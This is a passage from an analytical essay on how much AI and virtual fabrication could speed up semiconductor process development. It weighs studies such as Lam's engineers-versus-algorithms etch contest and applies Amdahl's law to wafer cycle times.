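Jamiolkowski cites the IBM work as proof that the software can find a better solution. The results on real wafers support that, but not any particular time saving. The results also aren't independent, because Coventor employees helped write the paper and IBM had helped Coventor adapt its software to chipmaking. Fried, one of the Coventor authors, had previously been IBM's chief technologist for 22 nm.

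Even if the nine-month saving was real, chip makers can't subtract it again from today's schedules, which already include much of the benefit. As early as 2005, the ITRS described process simulation as a cost-effective way to speed up progress, and Coventor says nearly every major chip maker uses its software.

Simulation can explore more options than real experiments. Jamiolkowski said a team could surround 40 or 50 real wafers with 500 to 1,000 virtual ones. He also mentioned a study at Imec, a Belgian research centre, that used one million virtual wafers to examine the wiring of a 5 nm process. Starting a million real wafers at 50 a day would take almost 55 years. But a million virtual wafers can all contain the same mistake, so they provide much less evidence than a million real ones.

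In *Yield Enhancement By Virtual Fabrication*, Wang and Chen report raising the simulated yield of a 7 nm memory cell from 48.4 to 99.0 percent, using a model of failures caused by misaligned connections. Part of the improvement came from tighter limits on variation, which are easy to set in software but may require better machines in a fab.

Lam's newer Fabtex software is designed for high-volume production. Engineers usually tackle the largest cause of lost yield first, but the fix can increase losses elsewhere. Fabtex combines a virtual process with the fab's measurements and recommends new targets, such as a slightly thinner film, to reduce several kinds of failure at once.

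Silicon Semiconductor's *Fabtex Yield Optimizer improves processes for high-volume Manufacturing* describes two unnamed customers. One used virtual fabrication to correct defects in a new product before making it, and reportedly saved months. The other used Fabtex on a defect involving many process steps, and confirmed the recommended fix on real wafers. The article gives no dates or yields. A saving of months is plausible for the first customer, because the defects would otherwise have appeared only in the electrical test at the end of the process, and the corrected wafers would have needed another full run.

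### Choosing the next experiment

Engineers can also use fewer wafers by learning more from each test. The usual machine-learning method is Bayesian optimization, which repeats three steps. A statistical model predicts the result of every possible recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule then picks the next recipe to test, and the result updates the model.

One common rule gives each recipe a score:

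score = predicted result + weight × uncertainty

Suppose the model predicts that a power close to those already tested will open 90 percent of the contact holes, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point. For a much higher power, it predicts 85 percent with an uncertainty of 6 points. If the weight is 2, the scores are 92 and 97, so the algorithm tests the higher power, even though the predicted result is worse. If only 80 percent of the holes open, the model lowers its predictions for similar settings, and the algorithm will probably choose a less similar setting for the next test.

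This works best when results arrive quickly. If every test needed a 120-day run, 16 tests in a row would take more than five years. The algorithm can instead choose several recipes at once for engineers to test in one split lot. But it has to choose all of them before any results are in, so each wafer provides less information.

### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues compared engineers with three such algorithms in a simulated version of the contact-hole etch. For each recipe, a player chose 11 settings and received six measurements of the resulting hole. Players tried to meet all the targets at the lowest cost. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting all the targets.

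Three of the six process engineers had more than seven years of experience, and the other three had less than one. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target after spending $105,000. The engineers made rapid progress at first, then struggled to meet the last few targets simultaneously.

The three algorithms started with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. Each ran 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The researchers stopped all but one of the other attempts at $105,000. They let that one continue, and it reached the target at $739,000.

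The algorithms did much better when they took over from the best engineer partway through. They received the engineer's results so far and a narrower range for each setting. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median total cost was $52,000, about half what the engineer spent alone. An earlier handover gave the algorithm too little information, and at the earliest one, no algorithm beat the engineer in more than 43 percent of its attempts. Waiting longer meant paying for more of the engineer's slow final adjustments.

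Much of the help may have come from the narrower ranges. A random recipe within them had a 0.27 percent chance of success, 90 times as high as before. The cost rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The algorithms tested one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers averaged four per batch, or $1,250 per recipe. The engineers could also consult images of the holes, which the algorithms did not use.

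Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. At four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for 21 batches. With $52,000, an engineer who hands over after spending $20,000 (an invented figure) on four batches leaves $32,000 for 16 single tests. That makes 20 rounds, so the team spends about half as much but finishes only one round earlier.

*Big data, little data, and virtual twins* (Gottscho, 2024) puts one round of etching, electron microscopy and image processing at 13.5 to 144.5 hours. Twenty-one consecutive rounds would take 12 to 126 days, even if the laboratory worked around the clock. Gottscho, a Lam executive who helped write the study, says the combined approach saves "countless hours", but the contest measured only cost.

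The researchers used a simulation because real wafers and machines vary, which would have made the comparison less fair and much more expensive. The simulation also made the task easier in one respect, because an engineer with real wafers may have to repeat a test to find out whether a small improvement is genuine.

### What has happened since

In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) report finding a suitable etch recipe in five iterations. They compare this with the earlier contest's figures of 84 for a senior engineer and at least 20 for Lam's combined approach. But they ran their test in a different simulation, because real trials cost too much, and the five iterations don't include the data used to train their model beforehand.

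The method also requires knowing how a slight change in each setting would affect the result. A simulation can calculate this directly, but a real machine can't. If engineers measured it by changing the 11 settings one at a time, five iterations would take 60 recipes.

*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on production wafers. An algorithm adjusted 11 settings of a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips. It ran 174 iterations on four wafers in about three weeks. An engineer typically needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm didn't clearly save time or material.

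It did reduce the need for an expert, because a technician could carry out the tests. One of its recipes cut 3.25 wafers an hour, against 3.01 for the engineer's. An engineer then improved the algorithm's recipe to 4.03 wafers an hour, with no clear loss of chip strength. Here the engineer was most useful at the end, the opposite of what happened in Lam's contest. Whether the engineer or the algorithm should go first may depend on the task and on how good the starting recipe is.

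Dicing is also unusually convenient to optimize. A technician can try dozens of laser recipes on different parts of one wafer and inspect the cuts straight away. A furnace, by contrast, treats the whole wafer the same way, and the effect of a transistor change may not be measurable for weeks.

Other studies have tuned individual film-deposition steps. *Small-Data Machine Learning Uncovers Decoupled Control Mechanisms of Crystallinity and Surface Morphology* (2026) reports using about 30 samples in three rounds to improve a film of gallium oxide, a material for power electronics. Testing a full grid of settings would have taken more than 100 samples. The paper calls this a fivefold reduction, although 100 divided by 30 is only 3.3. An experienced engineer also wouldn't normally test the whole grid.

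*Bayesian optimization for stable properties amid processing fluctuations in sputter deposition* (2024) looked for settings that would keep the properties of real molybdenum films stable when the process drifted. This is closer to what a fab needs than a search for the single best result.

Language models might supply some of the background knowledge that Lam's algorithms lacked. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) tests this idea on a simulated reactor that deposits films one atomic layer at a time. In *VPEvolve* (2026), a language-model agent develops recipes for correcting mask patterns and keeps notes on which changes worked and under what conditions. On two chip layers, its largest error in edge position was smaller than that of any of seven other methods. These tests ran in commercial software, where a failed attempt doesn't use up a wafer.

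### Why development has so little data

Most successful machine-learning systems train on large amounts of cheap data. Process engineers have only a small amount of expensive data, a problem Gottscho calls "little data". An etch with 11 settings and 20 possible values for each has about 200 trillion possible recipes, but engineers may be able to test only a hundred. Their data also become outdated when the materials or the layers underneath change. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab*, clean data on each new combination of layers are scarce.

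A model can fit a small data set well and still give bad predictions. A fairly simple equation with a constant, 11 settings, their squares and the product of every pair of settings has 78 coefficients. With 78 tests, it could match every result exactly, including the random errors, and then predict the next wafer's result poorly.

Simulation can supply more data, as Gottscho's figures for the etch contest show. The emulator in the last row is a neural network trained to imitate the simulator.

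| Source of data | Cost to set up | Cost per recipe | Time per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real process | Over $1 million for the machine | $1,000 | Half a day |
| Simulator | $100,000, apparently for staff time | $0.11 | 8 minutes |
| Emulator | $30,000 of simulated data | $0.0000003 | 0.0013 seconds |

The emulator's training data came from 240,533 simulations. The same number of real tests would cost about $240 million and take one machine almost 330 years. But the emulator can't be more accurate about real wafers than the simulator it imitates, and Lam's simulator reproduced real etching only qualitatively. Gottscho argues that such a model is still valuable for learning which methods work. A fab still has to test a particular recipe on wafers before using it.

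### From one recipe to a whole process

Success with one recipe may not carry over to a process with hundreds of steps. If each of the roadmap's 181 critical steps had 11 settings, there would be 1,991 settings and almost two million pairs. The settings in most pairs probably have little effect on each other, but engineers don't know in advance which pairs matter. They also can't test each step separately and assume that the best recipes will work together.

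The targets can also change. In Lam's contest, the players knew exactly what shape of hole they needed. In a real process, engineers might discover that a slightly narrower hole prevents short circuits in the next layer, so an etch recipe perfected for the original hole would be wrong. Similarly, an algorithm set to make IBM's gate cap as flat as possible could have succeeded and still left the process with too little tolerance for misalignment.

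By the time results from finished chips arrive, engineers have often changed other steps, so the results may no longer apply. *VPEvolve* describes the same problem in mask correction, where a lesson from one successful change can mislead as the rest of the recipe changes.

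## How much faster development could become

Even if AI did all the measurement, analysis and decision-making instantly, each learning cycle would still last as long as it takes to process the wafers. Coventor's figures are two months for wafers and one month for everything else, so development would become 1.5 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from processing wafers faster or using fewer cycles.

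### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that dates from 1967, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

total speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the part's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster it becomes. The total speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), however large s gets.

In Coventor's 90-day cycle, wafers take 60 days and all other work takes 30, so speeding up the other work can make the cycle at most 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as fast. Doing that work twice as fast shortens the cycle to 75 days, a speedup of 1.2. Doing it ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 63 days, a speedup of 1.43. Doing it a hundred times as fast shortens the cycle to 60.3 days, which saves only 2.7 more days.

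*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives a version for several parts that speed up by different amounts:

total speedup = 1 ÷ (w₁ ÷ s₁ + w₂ ÷ s₂ + …)

Each w is one part's share of the original time, and each s is that part's speedup. Both formulas assume that the parts do not overlap in time.

The table applies this rule to the figures from earlier sections. "Other work" means measurement, analysis and decisions together.

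| Starting point | Change | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days of wafers, 30 of other work | Remove the other work | 90 days | 60 days | 1.5× |
| The 2001 roadmap's year, with a new fault every month | Remove the time spent on faults | 8.6 cycles a year | 14.6 cycles a year | 1.7× |
| 120 days of wafers, 30 of other work | Remove the other work | 150 days | 120 days | 1.25× |
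| 120 days of wafers, 30 of other work | Cut wafer time to 50 days | 150 days | 80 days | 1.9× |
| 120 days of wafers, 30 of other work | Do both | 150 days | 50 days | 3× |
| Ten cycles of 60 + 30 days | Need only seven cycles | 900 days | 630 days | 1.4× |
| Ten cycles of 60 + 30 days | Need seven, and remove the other work | 900 days | 420 days | 2.1× |

None of the inputs was measured at a current node. The 60 and 30 days are Coventor's estimate, and the roadmap's figures were planning assumptions. Rapidus calls 120 days typical at 2 nm and promises 50. The 30 days of other work at 2 nm is a guess carried over from Coventor's older estimate. If that work has grown to 60 days, removing it would again make development 1.5× as fast. The drop from ten cycles to seven is invented, although three fewer cycles would match the nine months that one of Coventor's customers reportedly saved with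 virtual fabrication.

Using AI to speed up analysis helps more when wafers are also processed faster. If a cycle consists of 120 days for wafers and 30 days of other work, removing the other work makes the cycle 1.25 times as fast. If wafers take 50 days, removing the same 30 days makes it 1.6 times as fast.

Needing fewer cycles multiplies the gain. Ten cycles of 150 days take just over four years, while seven cycles of 50 days take less than one year, which is 4.3 times as fast. But this assumes that Rapidus keeps its promise and that measuring and thinking take no time.

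Removing all the other work is an extreme case, because some of it is physical, such as cutting a sample and photographing it. If we assume that ten of Coventor's 30 days go to measurements that AI can't shorten, the shortest possible cycle is 70 days, a speedup of 1.3 times.

### What raises or lowers these limits

Many teams already overlap their cycles, which leaves less time for AI to save. If a team uses preliminary results to start each new lot ten days after the last one finishes, and completes the analysis while the new wafers are in the fab, the cycle takes 70 days instead of 90. Removing those ten days would speed it up by a factor of only 1.17. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes a similar point about chip design, where a faster tool saves no time if its output already had to wait for a required review or a free slot on a machine.

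Faster analysis could still help this team by reducing the number of wafer lots it needs. If the full analysis were ready on the first day, the team would not have to plan lots from preliminary results, which may lead it to test the wrong thing.

Speeding up decisions made while a lot is in the fab would raise the limit on the overall speedup, because those decisions count as wafer time. Ten holds take 5.7 days by the earlier estimate if engineers work only on weekdays. Software that released those lots safely and immediately would cut wafer time from 60 days to about 54. If it also removed the 30 days of other work, the speedup would be 1.7 times instead of 1.5.

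The maximum speedup is even larger when a team can try its next idea on a lot that is already partway through the process, as in Bohn and Lapré's example. If the change affects a step halfway along, the wafers need only 30 more days instead of 60. With another 30 days of analysis and decisions, the cycle takes 60 days, and removing that work doubles the speed.

#### When everyone wants more wafers

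Faster analysis and decisions can also lengthen the queues in the fab. If a cycle shrinks from 90 days to 60 and the team starts the same number of lots in each cycle, it starts 50 percent more lots a year. A fab whose machines are already busy 80 percent of the time can't process them all.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain this could cost. Suppose the 60 days of wafer time consist of 20 days of raw process time and 40 days of queues. Suppose also that every machine is 80 percent busy and that queues grow with utilization as in Kingman's formula. Without the other work, the length of a cycle is:

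cycle = 20 days + 10 days × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

Eliminating a month of work would shorten the cycle to 60 days if utilization stayed at 80 percent. But shorter cycles bring more lots, which raise utilization and lengthen the queues. If the fab runs only these experiments, the two effects balance at about 86 percent utilization and a cycle of 83 days. That is a week shorter than before, a speedup of 1.08.

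The result is much better if experiments make up only a tenth of the fab's work, as they did at Intel's D2. The extra lots then raise utilization only to about 83 percent, and the cycle takes 68 days, a speedup of 1.3. Giving the experiments priority would recover most of the remaining speedup but delay production lots.

A development fab can avoid longer queues by buying more machines or by running a third fewer lots per cycle. Running fewer lots keeps the fab as busy as before, so the team gets the full 1.5× speedup if it learns as much from 16 lots as it did from 24. Better-chosen experiments could make that possible, but an AI that proposes more experiments would make the queues longer.

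AI could also shorten the queues directly. According to an August 2026 McKinsey analysis cited in *Between Spark and Silicon*, some uses of AI in fabs are associated with 3 to 5 percent higher equipment throughput. If every machine in the example became 5 percent faster and the fab started no extra lots, wafer time would fall from 60 days to about 50. A 3 percent speedup would cut it to 53. But the McKinsey figures cover only selected applications, and *Between Spark and Silicon* warns that a local gain may not speed up the machine that limits the whole fab. Fab owners may also prefer to use the extra capacity to make more chips.

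#### Time that AI can't shorten

Some experiments end with a test of fixed length. Adding the 1,000-hour stress test to a 90-day cycle lengthens it to 132 days. Removing the 30 days of other work would then shorten it to 102 days, a speedup of 1.3 times.

The same logic applies to the whole programme, because a company also has to order and install new machines, qualify materials from suppliers and train operators. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chain of dependent experiments determines 60 percent of the schedule and these other tasks determine 40 percent. Making the experiments 1.5 times as fast would then make the whole programme 1.25 times as fast, so a four-year programme would take about three years and two months.

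### Whether faster cycles shorten projects

All these calculations assume that a team needs the same number of cycles however fast it completes them. Research on real chip makers supports the idea that faster experiments help, but doesn't test that assumption.

Marco Iansiti's *How the Incumbent Can Win* comes closest to showing how much faster development could become. It links short iteration times to success with evolutionary improvements, and parallel experiments to success with revolutionary ones. But it measures success by product performance rather than development speed, so a company that used fast experiments to make a better chip by the same date would count as successful.

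AI that speeds up analysis would directly help an engineer refining a familiar etch, who has to see one result before choosing the next test. A team replacing the whole transistor can list dozens of unanswered questions on the first day, so it benefits more from running many lots at once, which requires machines. Companies moved from one approach to the other over time, so the same fab might benefit more from faster analysis at one node than at the next.

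Companies with more experience also need less experimentation, because the two can partly substitute for each other, according to *Experience, experimentation, and the accumulation of knowledge* (West and Iansiti, 2003). The study found that both were significantly correlated with performance in the semiconductor industry. Other measures of companies' commitment to research and how they organized it were not, including several that earlier studies had recommended. The study also follows Intel as it shifted towards more experimentation.

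If the two are substitutes, AI might help most by supplying experience. A system that can search every experiment a company has run could show a team that someone tried the same idea two nodes ago. Skipping the repeat would save a whole 90-day cycle, while analysing its results ten times faster would save at most 27 days. A new competitor with few records would benefit less from such a system.

Both studies report associations, which don't establish that running experiments faster makes projects finish on time. A company may run experiments quickly, keep its best engineers and finish its projects on time because it is well managed. Both studies also date from before EUV lithography and before a full run took four months.

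#### Turnaround and yield

Chip makers have long associated short wafer times with faster yield learning, partly because engineers find out sooner whether a fix worked. Shorter waits also give wafers less time to collect particles. A wafer's surfaces change while it waits, so two wafers that spend different times between the same two steps can come out differently.

Shortening wafer time may therefore speed up development more than Amdahl's law implies. Unlike faster analysis, shorter queues keep wafers cleaner, so more of the chips work and the results vary less, which makes each lot easier to interpret. Engineers would then miss fewer real improvements and repeat fewer tests.

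However, a fab with few breakdowns will have both short queues and good yields, so a simple comparison of fabs would show that short turnaround goes with fast learning even if neither caused the other. To test whether short turnaround speeds up learning, a fab would have to change the wafer time of some lots and leave everything else alone, for instance by giving priority to lots chosen at random.

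#### What faster learning is worth

In *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing*, Weber (2002) built a numerical model of a chip maker's finances and varied its inputs to see which improvements earn the most money. The speed of yield learning affected profit more than any other input did. Starting the ramp earlier, adding capacity, shrinking the chips and reducing the number of faults that remain at the end all brought diminishing returns.

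This supports spending money on faster learning, but the learning rate is an input to the model, so the model can't be used to determine whether better software would raise it. The results also depend on how prices and costs behave in the model, and the cost of a fab has risen enormously since 2002.

Weber's model also suggests that preparation early in process development is the key to successful yield learning. Good test structures, for example, take time to design but make every later failure easier to trace. A company that used AI only to get its first wafers into the fab sooner might lose more time later.

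#### More learning in the same time

People often use faster tools to do more work in the same time, so companies may choose not to finish development early. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, points to this counterargument, known as Gustafson's law.

A chip maker that cut its cycles from 90 days to 60 could finish ten cycles in 600 days instead of 900. Or it could keep the 900-day schedule, run 15 cycles and start production with a higher yield or a more ambitious transistor design. In that case the interval between nodes would stay the same, and someone who looked only at release dates would conclude that AI had made no difference.

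*The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes that agents can't speed up the new parts of a job, because a person has to work through them in sequence. This would matter in process development, where so much of each node is new. At Supreme Technologies, the memory maker that finished a year late, about 90 percent of the process steps were new. But the assumption that only people can handle novelty looks weak now that AI has proved long-standing mathematical conjectures in the past year.

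### Forecasts of AI's effect

Chen (2026), a senior architect at the AI chip design company Tenstorrent, makes the boldest forecast for hardware in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*. He expects development cycles to shrink to a third of their present length, and many advanced chip projects to take six to nine months. He writes that design problems that used to take weeks or even three months to fix now often take days, and that the turnaround for test chips is starting to move from months towards days. He doesn't give data or name projects.

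Chen writes mainly about designing chips for a process that someone else has already developed. A company can do most of that work on computers, but making the wafers still takes up much of his schedule. A 2 nm run of 120 days would fill 44 percent of a nine-month project and two-thirds of a six-month one. The shorter project would have two months left for design, testing and everything else, with no time for a second run if the first chip had a fault. A test-chip turnaround of days is possible for short loops, or for tests that need no new silicon, but even Rapidus promises no less than 15 days for a full run with priority.

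By Coventor's figures, a development cycle takes 90 days, 60 of them for the wafers alone, so even eliminating all the other work would make process development only 1.5 times as fast. AI could make it three times as fast by also halving the number of cycles. For example, ten 90-day cycles take 900 days, while five 60-day cycles take 300. Nobody has shown that AI can halve the number of cycles for a whole process, although in the Lam contest, having an algorithm take over from an engineer roughly halved the cost of developing one simulated etch.

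Chen expects production limits to become visible sooner as design speeds up. He also wants companies to reduce the waiting, coordination and handovers around the technical work. Rastogi's study of Intel suggests that this advice would also apply to process development.

#### Scenarios for 2027 to 2031

*Between Spark and Silicon* reaches more modest figures with the general version of Amdahl's law. It divides a chip project into five stages, from writing the design to testing finished chips, and assumes a speedup for each by about 2031. In the middle scenario, writing the design becomes four times as fast, and checking and debugging it twice as fast. Fabrication and assembly become only 1.03 times as fast, so their combined share of the schedule rises from 20 to 29 percent.

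All the shares and speedups in the paper are invented to show how the result depends on them. They can also serve as a test for process development. The last column of the next table applies the paper's fabrication speedups to Coventor's 60 days of wafers, and its checking and debugging speedups to the 30 days of other work. It leaves out the paper's small allowance for extra record-keeping.

| Scenario | Speedup of wafers | Speedup of other work | Chip project, from design to tested chip | Coventor's learning cycle |
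|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.00× | 1.3× | 1.16× | 1.08× |
| Central | 1.03× | 2× | 1.47× | 1.23× |
| Stretch | 1.10× | 4× | 2.00× | 1.45× |

Process development gains less than chip design in every row because wafers take up more of its time. The assumed speedups could easily be too low, since AI has exceeded most forecasts of the past 18 months. But if the wafer speedup stayed at 1.10×, even an infinite speedup of the other work would raise the last figure only to 1.65×.

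The paper also argues that avoiding repeated fabrication could matter more than speeding up any single stage. As with the extra checks on experimental lots, this is a reason to use AI to look for mistakes before the wafers start, because a few days of checking can avoid the need to repeat a 120-day run.

#### What happens when ideas become cheap

Fields that need no laboratory show how fast a cycle of testing and revision can run once people no longer limit its speed. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes the mathematical problem of finding the largest possible network under certain rules. A public table lists the records for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and early October 2026, contributors set 192 new records across 80 of those versions. A computer can check each new network immediately and use the result in the next search.

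*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how much of the delay in checking results each can remove. Chip process developers can remove that delay only in a simulator.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) combines an analysis of about 207,000 research sessions with a survey and an economic model. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with present AI and rise as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every non-physical stage. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not predictions.

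In a simple Amdahl calculation, a 15-fold gain is possible only if physical work takes up less than 7 percent of the original time. In Coventor's learning cycle, wafers take up 67 percent, so the same AI that multiplied a statistics department's output by 15 would make this cycle 1.5 times as fast.

Saving engineers' hours may shorten the schedule even less. If AI saved each engineer one day of a five-day week, and the 30 days of other work shrank by the same fifth, Coventor's cycle would be six days shorter, a speedup of 1.07. Much of those 30 days is spent waiting, so the real saving might be smaller.

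If thinking speeds up but wafer processing doesn't, ideas will pile up faster than a fab can test them. A team that can test only ten ideas can pick better ones if it has 40 to choose from, so the backlog isn't harmful in itself. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), the Google scientist Annalisa Pawlosky says that choosing which experiments to run is becoming the constraint, because an AI can generate thousands of ideas and a laboratory can't test them all. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating such ideas the new bottleneck. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists also need good reasons before they pay for a test.

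DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that these bottlenecks would remain even if AI could choose among ideas and check results as well as produce good ideas. He accepts that AI will make this reasoning easier, but it can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. In the contact-hole experiment, an AI could predict how more etching power would affect the transistors below, but it would be guessing if no earlier wafer had been etched at that power.

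AI could also shorten development by improving the choice of experiments so that fewer cycles are needed, and the 1.5× limit doesn't apply to this saving. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can improve the next experiment by comparing past results with competing explanations on a scale no person could match. How many cycles this could save depends on how much unused information the existing data contain. Yu and colleagues estimate that engineers look at only 3 to 5 percent of the data, which suggests there may be plenty, but they were promoting software that searches the rest.

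In a survey reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most commonly because research tasks would take less time. The respondents were academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than average. Liao and colleagues also note that faster tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecked. Two of the three work for OpenAI, and the other is a paid contractor there.

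The gains may also depend on who uses the AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model research as a set of tasks done by ordinary scientists and AI experts. In their model, better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of the scientists are AI experts. They also regard human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse, as they usually are in process development.

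DeBardeleben argues that institutions will keep some decisions for people, because giving an AI agent control of an experiment doesn't transfer responsibility to it. For a chip maker, this probably means that managers will still hold phase reviews, while AI prepares the evidence and releases short loops within agreed limits. Keeping a two-week review at the end of a 900-day programme would add very little time.

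Fast cycles can refine the wrong process faster if all the experiments in a programme rest on the same mistaken assumption, even though each one may look sensible. DeBardeleben recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the assumption wrong. With Jamiolkowski's 50 experimental wafers a day, reserving a tenth would give a team one 25-wafer lot for these experiments every five days.
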